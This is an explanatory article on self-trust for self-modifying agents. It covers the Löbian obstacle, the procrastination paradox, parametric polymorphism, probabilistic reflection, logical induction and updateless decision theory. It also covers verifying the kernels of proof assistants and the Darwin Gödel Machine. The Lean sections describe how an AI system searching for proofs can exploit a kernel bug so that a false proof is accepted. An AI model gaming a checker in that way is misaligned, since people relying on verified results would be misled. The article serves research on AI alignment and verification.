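Yudkowsky described a more general form of this failure in "The Procrastination Paradox", a MIRI workshop note listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Fallenstein and Soares explain it with a button in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). The agent's goal is for someone to press the button at some time, no matter when. At each step, the agent can press it or leave it to a successor with the same goal and choice. Suppose the agent waits whenever it can prove that waiting achieves the goal, and presses the button otherwise. With Herreshoff's theories, agent n reasons as follows.

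1. My successor will either press the button or wait.
2. If it waits, it will have a proof in Hₙ₊₁ that someone presses the button later.
3. Hₙ has reflection for Hₙ₊₁, so in that case someone does press it later.
4. Either way, someone presses the button, so I can wait.

Every agent in the line reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button, although every Hₙ proves that somebody will. The argument assumes only that each theory has reflection for the next, so any endless series of this kind that a machine can list proves something false, whatever condition its axioms contain.

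If all the agents instead use ZFC, the ordinary set theory with the axiom of choice, step 3 fails and the first agent presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". A way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

A deadline removes the paradox. If someone has to press the button within ten steps, the tenth agent cannot wait, and the earlier ones are right to rely on it. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* points out that the same holds whenever the line of successors has to end, as in a finite universe. Another doubted that agents in real life could keep leaving the button to their successors forever. The best answer this commenter could find was that people see at once that they have to press the button now, so the formal model leaves out something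 about how people reason. A simpler answer is that even with a deadline, H₀ still proves that set theory is inconsistent, and an agent could act on that or some other false theorem long before the deadline.

### Trusting a successor only to be consistent

In December 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Christiano found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only true statements, each of which proves that the next is consistent. *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) keeps Herreshoff's condition but weakens the conclusion. The theory Fₙ consists of PA and one axiom, "if n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in set theory, then Fₙ₊₁ is consistent".

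This is enough for some goals because of Hilbert's answer to Weyl. A consistent theory that can carry out calculations proves no false universal arithmetical statement, and this argument can be formalized in PA. An agent using Fₙ can therefore trust its successor's proofs of such statements. If the world is computable, "The world is never destroyed" is a universal statement of this kind, because a calculation can check whether the world still exists at any given time. "Someone presses the button at some time" is not universal, so the agent cannot justify waiting and presses the button.

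F₀ is consistent if set theory is, and the proof is short. If set theory were inconsistent, there would be a smallest number n that codes a contradiction in it. The axiom of Fₙ would then add nothing to PA. Fₙ₋₁ would amount to PA + Con(PA), Fₙ₋₂ would add the consistency of that theory, and so on down to F₀. Set theory proves that all such theories are consistent, so it proves "if set theory is inconsistent, F₀ is consistent". If F₀ were inconsistent, set theory would prove that too, and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent set theory cannot do this. If set theory is consistent, the later theories are therefore consistent too, which makes all their axioms true.

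Each Fₙ proves slightly more than the next, because it proves Con(Fₙ₊₁). But their proof-theoretic ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some generation on they all have the same ordinal. Fallenstein conjectured that every Fₙ has the ordinal of PA.

Fallenstein and Soares applied this series to agents that maximize expected utility and treat rewriting themselves as one more physical action. Each agent has a safe default, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. The component may propose another action only with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. This means comparing two infinite sums of rewards. If later rewards count for less and less, so that the totals are finite, the comparison is equivalent to a universal statement about finite parts of the sums. The agent can then approve an endless sequence of rewrites.

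A Gödel machine faces a further problem because it continues unchanged unless it can prove that a rewrite is strictly better. If its theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any proposal, including, by luck, the best possible one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is an improvement.

### Parametric polymorphism

In both of these series, every agent has to use a different theory from its parent's. Another of Fallenstein's constructions, parametric polymorphism, lets all the agents use a single theory, P. P adds a constant κ (kappa) to PA but has no axiom saying which natural number κ is. For every formula A, it has this axiom:

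If κ > 0 and P proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

(A may contain other variables, so one axiom can cover every action a successor might take.) We can show by induction that the axioms of P are true whichever number κ stands for.

1. If κ is 0, the axioms hold because "κ > 0" is false.
2. Suppose the axioms hold when κ is n. Then everything P proves also holds when κ is n.
3. Now let κ be n + 1, and suppose P proves A(κ). By step 2, A(n) is true. Since n is κ − 1, the axiom holds for n + 1 as well.

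An agent using P performs an action only if P proves that the action keeps the world safe for κ steps. Suppose it considers handing over to an exact copy of itself in one harmless step. The copy will act only if P proves that its action is safe for κ steps from then on. If κ > 0, the parent can conclude that the copy's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The handover adds one more safe step, giving the κ steps the rule requires. If κ = 0, there is nothing to prove. The parent can therefore approve the copy, and the copy can approve another. Since P's theorems hold for every value of κ, we can conclude from outside P that the world stays safe for any number of steps.

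The button has to be pressed within κ steps. If κ is 0, the agent has to press it now. P cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that waiting is safe, and the agent presses at once.

This construction lets the agents' trust tile indefinitely, but it leaves two of the other desiderata unmet, and Weaver had shown that no theory can have coherent quantified belief. If the agent learns from a colleague, or from its own reasoning, that P proves A(κ), it can conclude at most A(κ − 1). It is also unclear what κ would mean to an agent that believed P, since nothing in the world corresponds to κ. MIRI's list of workshop reports includes one by Fallenstein on a version in which mathematical strength does decrease.

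### Weaver's assertibility

Weaver kept a single theory and changed the condition under which an agent may act. He added a predicate "assertible", meaning roughly that a sentence has a perfect rational justification, whether or not anyone has formalized it. The theory allows the inference from A to "A is assertible" but has no axiom for the reverse. It also drops excluded middle for sentences that contain the predicate. The sentence "this sentence is not assertible" is then refutable, and no contradiction follows.

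A further axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. By going through a proof line by line, the theory can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and that its own consistency is too. This doesn't conflict with the second incompleteness theorem, because the theory cannot infer that it is consistent from the fact that its consistency is assertible.

Weaver's agent may act on "A is assertible" whenever it may act on A. His simpler rule, which accepts a proof of A or a proof that A is provable, misses some cases that this one covers. Suppose the agent proves "A is true or A is provable" without finding out which. The simpler rule would let it act if it had proved either half, but not if it has proved only the combination. In Weaver's theory, each half implies that A is assertible, so the agent may act. Similarly, if the agent proves that every A(n) is provable, it may act as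 though every A(n) were true, even if it cannot prove that they all are.

The rule is safe only if the arithmetical axioms are true, not just consistent. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" is consistent, but it proves that 0 = 1 is provable and therefore assertible, so an agent using it would have permission to do anything.

Delegation remains difficult because every generation adds a layer of assertibility. If a successor acts only on proofs that its action makes "the goal is achieved" assertible, its parent can conclude only that it is assertible that "the goal is achieved" is assertible. Weaver therefore lets the first agent act on κ₁ layers, the second on κ₂ = κ₁ − 1, the third on κ₃ = κ₂ − 1, and so on forever. No ordinary number κ₁ allows this, but the axioms are consistent because a proof can mention only finitely many of them. By the same reasoning, each agent also has permission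 to leave the button to the next. Weaver doubted that the problem as posed can be solved without such nonstandard numbers. He also suggested letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty in the logics that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use for knowledge and belief. In many of these logics, whatever an agent knows is true, and the derivability conditions hold. If the agent can also form self-referential sentences, then by Löb's theorem such a logic proves every statement. The paper proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

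### What was still missing in 2015

MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced Fallenstein and Soares's review of this work. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on proofs, but considered proofs the best formal model then available of how an agent could reason in general terms about a smarter successor. Later that year, Demski's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) reported on a MIRI workshop. He wrote that parametric polymorphism and Fallenstein's consistency series already avoided both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. This made it harder to say what was wrong with the two approaches, so the participants looked for harder tests.

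In one test, an agent facing a difficult decision sees an exact copy of itself work through the same decision and choose an action. None of these designs lets the agent simply take the same action, though it seems that this would save time. A commenter thought the designs were right to prevent this, because if an agent trusted such evidence, someone could make it take an arbitrary action by telling it that it was about to do so. The agent would conclude that the action was safe and take it. Demski then specified that the copy must have made the decision on its own.

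Another test considers an agent with a strict safety requirement, which has a reason to destroy itself if it cannot prove it will remain safe. Agents in Herreshoff's or Fallenstein's series can avoid this by replacing themselves with a successor, but they would want to do so every time they examined their own code. An agent using parametric polymorphism can leave itself unchanged. Yudkowsky objected that this agent passes the test only technically, because it trusts its future self merely because that self comes later in time.

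| Construction | When does someone press the button? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A finite series such as T₇, T₆, …, T₀ | by the last generation | any further successors after seven handovers |
| Herreshoff's series | never | truth, since every theory proves that set theory is inconsistent |
| Fallenstein's consistency series | at once | trust in a successor's proofs of anything except universal statements |
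| Parametric polymorphism | at once | full trust in proofs about the present decision, and goals without a limit of κ steps |
| Weaver's layers of assertibility | possibly never | a fixed rule for when to act, and any ordinary number of layers |

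## Does reasoning with probabilities avoid the problem?

The agents in all these constructions act on proofs, so they either accept a sentence or do not. An agent could instead give each sentence a probability and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic beliefs. He did not show that such agents would approve their successors, which Demski and colleagues tried to show in 2025.

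### Where Löb's proof breaks

Suppose a system has a symbol P for its own probabilities and proves "if A has probability at least 80%, then A". To imitate Löb's proof, we use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability at least 90%, then A". The system's information about its own probabilities may be accurate only to within a small margin, so suppose L has probability at least 91%.

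1. The system is then almost certain that L has probability at least 90%.
2. L and "L has probability at least 90%" together imply A. So A has a probability of about 91% or more, which is above 80%.
3. By assumption, A follows. The system has therefore proved "if L has probability at least 91%, then A".
4. Löb's proof would now infer L. But L also covers probabilities between 90% and 91%, and step 3 does not.

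We can make the gap as small as we like but cannot close it. The theorem fails, as well as this proof of it. A system that can prove that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 can also prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 80%. It therefore proves "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 80%, then 0 = 1", whose first half is false, without proving 0 = 1. PA cannot do the same with provability, because it would have to prove that 0 = 1 has no proof.

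The margin is essential. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers adding a principle of exact self-knowledge to a minimal theory of probability. Under this principle, if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

1. Suppose λ has probability 1. By exact self-knowledge, "λ has probability 1" also has probability 1.
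2. That sentence is equivalent to the negation of λ, so λ and its negation both have probability 1, which is impossible.
3. So λ does not have probability 1. This is equivalent to λ, so the theory has proved λ.
4. Whatever the theory proves has probability 1, so λ has probability 1 after all. This is a contradiction.

### Probabilities that describe themselves

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proved in 2013 that a system can, in principle, represent its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents this result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem, because a language that cannot define its own truth can still contain a symbol for its own probabilities.

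They start with a formal theory T and consider the structures that satisfy it. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if we can get it by giving these structures weights that add up to 1, so that the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the structures in which it is true. Theorems of T then have probability 1. The assignment must also satisfy a reflection requirement, for all fractions a and b:

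If the probability of A lies strictly between a and b, then the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b" has probability 1.

Now let W be equivalent to "the probability of W is below ½".

| Suppose W has probability | The assignment is then certain that P(W) is | So W has probability |
|---|---|---|
| above ½ | above ½ | 0, a contradiction |
| below ½ | below ½ | 1, a contradiction |
| exactly ½ | between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on | ½ is allowed |

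The only possible probability for W is ½. But the assignment cannot give probability 1 to the value being exactly ½, because W would then be false and have probability 0. Instead, it gives probability ½ to the value being below ½ and probability ½ to the value being ½ or more. It also gives probability 1 to the value being within any given positive fraction of ½. In some of the structures, the value that the symbol P assigns to W differs from ½ by an infinitesimal amount.

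*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* outlines the proof that a suitable assignment exists for all sentences at once. For each coherent assignment Q, the proof uses the set of coherent assignments that describe Q correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to every true statement that a value of Q lies between two fractions. The goal is to show that some assignment correctly describes itself.

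For W alone, we can see the solution by graphing the probability that a correct description of Q gives W against the probability that Q gives W. If Q gives W less than ½, every correct description gives W probability 1. If Q gives W more than ½, every correct description gives it 0. If Q gives W exactly ½, the description may give W any value from 0 to 1, because knowing that Q's value is extremely close to ½ does not settle whether it is below ½. The graph therefore stays at 1 until ½, drops vertically to 0 there, and stays at 0 afterwards. It crosses the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, at ½. If we demanded exact self-knowledge, the vertical line would be missing and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

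Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to infinitely many sentences. It applies because every Q has at least one correct description, any mixture of two correct descriptions is also correct, and a limit of correct descriptions is still correct.

### What the 2013 result does not provide

According to the *Walkthrough*, an assignment that satisfies the reflection requirement cannot give probability 1 to the general statement of that requirement without contradiction. As with the proof-based agents, the system has each instance of the requirement but not the generalization.

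A coherent assignment can also give probability 1 to the claim that someone will press the button at some time, but probability 0 to the button being pressed at each particular time. This is possible because the structures may contain "infinite" numbers, and the button may be pressed only at one of those. So coherence alone does not rule out the procrastination paradox.

The most serious limitation is that the proof gives no algorithm for computing a coherent assignment, and Gödel's first theorem shows that none exists for PA. If a machine could calculate such an assignment to any desired accuracy, it could complete PA by going through the sentences one by one and adding each sentence or its negation, whichever it first found to have a probability above one third given the choices made so far. The first theorem rules out any such mechanical completion.

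A machine can still approach a coherent assignment by repeatedly revising its guesses. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) constructs such an assignment from Feferman's observation that PA can define a complete and consistent extension of itself. The machine's guesses for each sentence eventually settle, but we can't be sure at any stage that they have.

### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, including Critch and Soares, gave a standard for judging such revisions. A reasoner with limited time needs probabilities even for questions that a calculation would settle, such as whether the 10^100th digit of π is a 7. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of their work, explains the standard using a stock market as an analogy. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The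 reasoner's probability for a sentence on a given day is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell that sentence's share.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. ("Efficient" means that the time to calculate each day's trades grows at most polynomially with the number of days.) Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing sentences of the form "this distant digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, and only a tenth of them turn out to be true. A trader who keeps selling shares in these sentences, each paying $1 if its sentence is true, gains an average of about 10 cents per share. To stop the losses, the reasoner has to lower its price towards 10 cents, even though it cannot yet calculate the digits.

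Garrabrant and his colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the standard. It lists the efficient strategies, limits their budgets, and each day searches for prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because each strategy's trades must vary continuously with the prices. For the same reason, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below ½" causes no contradiction, and its price approaches ½.

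A logical inductor comes to trust its own future prices. Conditional on its price for a sentence being above 90% on some later day, its price today is at least about 90%. Its price today also approaches the average price it expects later, because if it predictably expected a price to rise from 50 to 60 cents, a trader could buy now and sell later. Löb's theorem does not prevent this kind of trust, because the trust never amounts to certainty. If the inductor learns its mathematics from PA, its price for Con(PA) settles strictly between 0 and 1. But over time it becomes confident that there is no PA proof of 0 = 1 up to lengths far beyond those it has checked.

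All these guarantees hold only in the limit. Demski and colleagues point out that the early prices can be almost anything. An inductor may even assign probability 1 to a false sentence and later revise it. The standard rules out only an endless series of such mistakes that an efficient trader could identify, and it sets no deadline for the last one. This may be tolerable for a forecaster, but an agent that rewrites itself because of one early mistake may lose the ability to correct it.

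### When would an expected-utility agent rewrite itself?

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's theorems of March 2025 concern choices as well as beliefs. An agent's policy assigns an action to each observation the agent might make. A self-modifying action changes the policy by forcing a particular response to some other observation. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron can also pretend to. The design tiles if the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to all the others.

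The theorems are about updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent chooses the response it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being willing to pay is worth $45 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that would refuse after seeing heads therefore has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss, while a UDT agent doesn't need to because it would pay anyway.

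Dai described two versions. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once, while UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately.

| Theorem | Agent | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UDT 1.1 | Policy Fairness |
| 2 | UDT 1.0 | Policy Fairness, Policy Coordination |
| 3 | UDT 1.0 | Fine-Grained Fairness, Limited Self-Modification, Knowledge of Decision Procedure, Action Coordination, Faith in Joint Argmax |
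| 4 | UDT 1.0 | the first three of Theorem 3, Naive Action Coordination, Faith in Argmax |

Policy Fairness means that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, however the agent produces that behaviour. Theorem 1 follows directly, because every policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart without it that behaves identically. But an agent that has already chosen its response to every possible observation never has to trust a later decision. The theorem therefore does not cover the case that made trust difficult, in which a parent cannot predict its successor.

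UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, and the decisions can be poorly coordinated. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red, even though it would gain by forcing both presses to be green. Policy Coordination excludes these cases by assuming that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent also judges each of that policy's actions to be at least as good as its own.

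The paper treats Theorem 2 as unsatisfactory. It says the agent trusts itself only because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### Faith in Joint Argmax

Theorem 3 is an attempt to derive this trust from what the agent knows about how it decides. Suppose that in the morning an agent can force its own choice for the afternoon.

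1. Forcing a choice is worth exactly as much as taking the harmless counterpart and learning that the afternoon self will make that choice anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness).
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action without self-modification and an afternoon action.
3. The best combination is worth no more than the best such morning action, given that the afternoon self does "whatever the best combination prescribes" (Faith in Joint Argmax).
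4. The afternoon action in the best combination is also the one that looks best when the agent considers the afternoon by itself (Action Coordination).
5. The agent is certain that its afternoon self will choose what looks best in this sense (Knowledge of Decision Procedure). So the condition in step 3 adds nothing, and forcing the choice is no better than the best ordinary morning action.

"Argmax" means the option with the highest value. In step 3, the agent may not know which option this is, but it must value it at least as highly as if it knew. Suppose the best combination is worth 10 and prescribes selling a share in the afternoon. The agent has not finished the calculation and thinks there is a 10% chance that the result will be some other choice, worth 0. It then values "whatever my calculation picks" at 9 and "sell" at 10, so it prefers to force the sale now. Faith in Joint Argmax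 rules out this doubt.

Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The theorem also severely restricts self-modification. Each modification changes only one response, always succeeds and cannot force further modifications. Because the agent's expectations also refer to its own expectations, it needs something like the 2013 assignment, which no machine can calculate.

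Logical induction can be computed, but it does not fit UDT well. UDT relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start, when the probabilities a logical inductor assigns are nearly arbitrary. Demski's essay *coherent care* acknowledges that needing a starting set of probabilities is a real drawback of UDT, and asks which mathematical truths those probabilities should already include.

### Attempts to weaken the assumption

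*Tiling Without Omniscience* allows the value in step 3 to fall short by some amount, which is 1 in the share example. It proves that the agent then prefers self-modification by at most that amount. If the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and its estimates of the rewards become accurate, the average shortfall approaches zero.

The average shortfall can be small even if rare failures continue. If the shortfall is 1 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 0 in all other rounds, the average after 1,000 rounds is only 0.003. But the agent may still want to rewrite itself in infinitely many rounds.

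Action Coordination also needs support. One option is to assume that the agent's choice in one situation carries no information about its choice in another, and that one action is best regardless of the other choice. Another is to have the agent keep trying every combination of ordinary actions. In *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, such experiments break the proof because a successor that experiments does not always take the best action. *Tiling Without Omniscience* makes the experiments ever rarer, so they no longer affect the average. It does not require the agent to try an irreversible modification, because the harmless counterpart gives the same information under the fairness assumption. This method does not work for an agent that decides only once.

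Following a suggestion from Garrabrant, Demski has pursued a different idea, which is to let an agent's separate decisions communicate. According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), the first proof sketch was wrong, and several drafts of a formal version followed.

### Has the difficulty gone away?

By late 2024, Demski had "lost interest" in the Löbian approach to tiling, as he wrote in answer to a question about a call for collaborators. Probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also considered expected utility a better description of how agents behave. This is the judgement of one researcher, who knew of nobody else from the earlier work still studying tiling. It does not extend to cooperation, where Löb's theorem was useful. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* notes that the theorem fails for probabilities,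 which removes the obstacle to self-trust but also the proof that two programs will cooperate. Demski therefore hopes to use Payor's lemma for cooperation.

Reasoning with probabilities removes the original contradiction. A proof-based agent needed a stronger theory to get from "my successor has a proof that this action achieves the goal" to "this action achieves the goal". An expected-utility agent instead has to get from "my later self will choose the option it calculates to be best" to "that choice will be as good as the best one I can see now". Löb's theorem does not rule out this inference, and an agent that can already work out its later choices can easily make it.

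For an agent that cannot work them out, the 2025 theorems assume the step instead of deriving it. Logical induction and later work on Faith in Joint Argmax justify similar steps only in the limit or on average. Nobody has yet shown that a machine with limited time can justify the step for a particular rewrite before finding out how the new version will choose.

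## How do working systems establish that they can be trusted?

The limit affects proof assistants and self-modifying programs in practice. A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and its developers would like to prove that it accepts only correct ones. A self-modifying program needs a reason to keep a change to its own code. Neither can get full assurance from its own theory, so people also rely on a stronger theory, an unproved assumption or a test.

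### The trusted kernel

No mathematician can personally check every result they use, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The proof assistant Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, addresses this problem. Users write proofs as code, often with help from automatic tools, and Lean expands the code into a fully detailed formal proof. A small component called the kernel then checks every step. The automatic tools don't need to be free of mistakes, because the kernel rejects any wrong proof they produce.

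Someone who relies on a theorem checked this way still has to trust three things:

- The rules of the kernel's logic are consistent.
- The kernel applies those rules correctly.
- The formal statement says what its author meant.

A proof assistant can in principle prove that its own kernel follows its rules. The second incompleteness theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only the consistency of the rules, and a proof that the kernel follows them does not show that they never lead to a contradiction.

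### HOL Light and higher-order logic

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) lists HOL Light, Coq and Isabelle among the proof assistants that have been used to verify themselves. HOL Light uses higher-order logic, in which every object has a type and quantifiers can range over functions as well as numbers. In 2006 John Harrison used HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel and got around Gödel's theorem in two ways.

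One way was to remove the axiom of infinity, which provides a type with infinitely many members. Without it, every type can be finite. For example, there are two truth values and four functions from truth values to truth values. The full logic can collect all these finite types in one infinite set, so it can prove that the logic without the axiom is consistent. The other way was to keep the axiom of infinity and add a stronger one, which provides a collection large enough to interpret every type of the full logic. HOL Light with the stronger axiom proves that HOL Light without it is consistent.

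In both cases the proof uses a stronger theory than the one it verifies, as when an agent using T₁ approves a successor using T₀. The proofs cannot reassure anyone who doubts the extra axiom. But a programming error, such as confusing two variables with the same name, would affect the kernel with or without that axiom, so the verification is useful evidence about the code.

In 2015 Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar applied the same idea to reflection in HOL4, a related proof assistant. For a given sentence A, their tools produce a proof of "if A is provable in higher-order logic, then A". By assuming that a large cardinal exists, they can construct a structure that satisfies higher-order logic. Whatever the logic proves is true in this structure, and the tools prove that A means the same inside the structure as outside it. By assuming an infinite series of large cardinals, they also implemented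 a relative of parametric polymorphism.

They did not try the method on a program that replaces itself. A reviewer quoted in Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) noted that they had apparently not built a working checker for proofs represented inside the logic, which such a program would need. Soares agreed, and reported that a follow-up project led by Kumar was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

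### The kernels of Coq and Lean

In Coq, now called Rocq, each sentence corresponds to a type, and a proof of the sentence is a program of that type. To check a proof, the kernel may have to run parts of it, for example to confirm that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same. The MetaCoq project wrote a checker for Coq in Coq and proved it correct, assuming that these computations always end.

That assumption implies that Coq is consistent. A proof of a contradiction would be a program whose type has no basic values. If every computation ends, this program would produce a basic value of that type, which is impossible. So by the second theorem, if Coq is consistent, it cannot prove the assumption. According to Carneiro, MetaCoq also took as an axiom that the checker for whether recursive definitions terminate is correct. Bugs in that checker had made Coq unsound in the past.

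The assumption would be false for Lean, because a never-ending computation constructed by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel works in Lean's logic. Carneiro's checker, Lean4Lean, is written in Lean and avoids the assumption by stopping with an error if its calls nest more than 1,000 deep. It might therefore reject a valid proof, but the limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Checking Mathlib took Lean4Lean 59 minutes in Carneiro's test, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

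In the 2026 version of the paper, Carneiro proves that the main part of Lean4Lean follows the rules of Lean's logic for a fixed set of definitions, but the proof does not yet cover adding new ones. It also depends on conjectures, such as that an expression has essentially only one type. Carneiro published a proof of this in 2019, but it contained an error.

Whether Lean's rules are consistent is a separate question. In 2019, Carneiro proved the consistency of an earlier version's rules from set theory with extra axioms, which state for each number n that there are n inaccessible cardinals. His proof existed only on paper. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a talk abstract for the POPL conference, confirms that nobody had formalized such a proof by January 2026.

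| Verification | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, axiom removed | the logic without infinity is consistent | the axiom of infinity |
| HOL Light, axiom added | the full logic is consistent | a larger collection of sets |
| Fallenstein and Kumar | "if A is provable, then A", for a given A | a large cardinal |
| MetaCoq | the checker is correct | computations end, and the check on recursion works |
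| Lean4Lean | most of the checker follows Lean's rules | several conjectures about those rules |

Carneiro also found a serious bug in the official kernel while working out why an attempt to prove a lemma had failed. Lean stores a short summary of the variables in each expression. In an expression nested about 16.8 million levels deep, the summary overflowed to 0, as if the expression had no variables, and a contradiction followed. The developers fixed the bug, but the verification still assumes something about these summaries that Lean can prove false, although Lean cannot actually build an expression that violates it. Anything follows from a false assumption, so readers have to check that the proof does not exploit this one.

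### A false refutation of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that we eventually reach 1 if we start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. In July 2026 Kumar produced a proof that the conjecture is false, and both the Lean kernel and an independent checker, nanoda, accepted it. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* explains that the proof was wrong and exploited a bug in the kernel.

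The bug was in Lean's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type consists of everything we can build by stated rules, as we build the natural numbers from 0 by adding 1. It is nested if its rules use another such type, as when a tree is a list of smaller trees. Lean 3 translated nested types into simpler ones before they reached the kernel, and nobody reported a soundness bug in its kernel. Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel because the translation was slow and did not cover every case. This enlarged the trusted part, and the bug was in the added code. Lean4Lean had the same bug, in a part that Carneiro's proof did not yet cover.

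Nanoda did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar's proof exploited both. In an account quoted in *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the developers point out that independent checking still helps, because a false proof has to get past two programs with different faults. It helps less when the proof's author is looking for such faults. Kumar had worked with an AI model, and according to the release notes of Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin and GPT-5.6 Sol found another kernel bug the same month. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find a bug instead of a proof.

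### What Lean contributes to AI-generated proofs

AI systems proved many new theorems in 2026, with varying reliance on Lean. Patey rewrote the lemma that Claude had proved for his paper on trees so that readers can follow the argument. AxiomProver, a system from the startup Axiom, writes its proofs in Lean, and mathematicians then add an explanation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends almost entirely on Lean.

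The Riemann hypothesis says that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there is no paper, only a four-page note. Alpöge did not publish the version in ordinary language, which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

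The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. The Chinese news site 科学网 (2026), in *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证*, describes their four checks:

1. The formal statement comes directly from Mathlib, where specialists in Lean and in number theory had reviewed it.
2. Dozens of researchers compiled the code without errors and obtained identical proof files.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem in the code is the one in Mathlib.
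4. The official kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, came with formal proofs that they are correct relative to set theory, so here too the assurance comes from a theory outside the system. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a universal arithmetical statement. By Hilbert's answer to Weyl, Lean's proof therefore shows that the hypothesis is true if Lean's logic is consistent, and nobody has to believe that the infinite sets in the proof exist.

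Machines can carry out the last three checks, but people have to decide whether a formal statement says what they meant. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that none of the main files used Lean's command for skipping a proof or added their own axioms, which a program can confirm. But a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean causes no error message and leads to a correct proof of a different theorem. The certificate for Alpöge's proof covers only Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, not the generalized hypothesis that Alpöge also announced.

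The same is true of verified software. The compression program discussed in *who watches the watchers* has a Lean proof that compressing any file smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem. The theorem also does not cover decompressing a damaged file.

A certificate does not explain a proof either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao places Alpöge's result at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

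### From the Gödel machine to the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber first described in 2003, rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. The proof starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, code, environment and goal, so it can be trusted only if those axioms are accurate. For example, if the designers describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

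Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for realistic systems. Giving a coding agent more tools might seem certain to help, but a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. They therefore replaced proof with tests. Their system starts with one agent, a program through which a language model can run commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

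1. Choose a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have the parent study the records of its own test results, propose a new feature and add it to its code. The language model itself does not change.
3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
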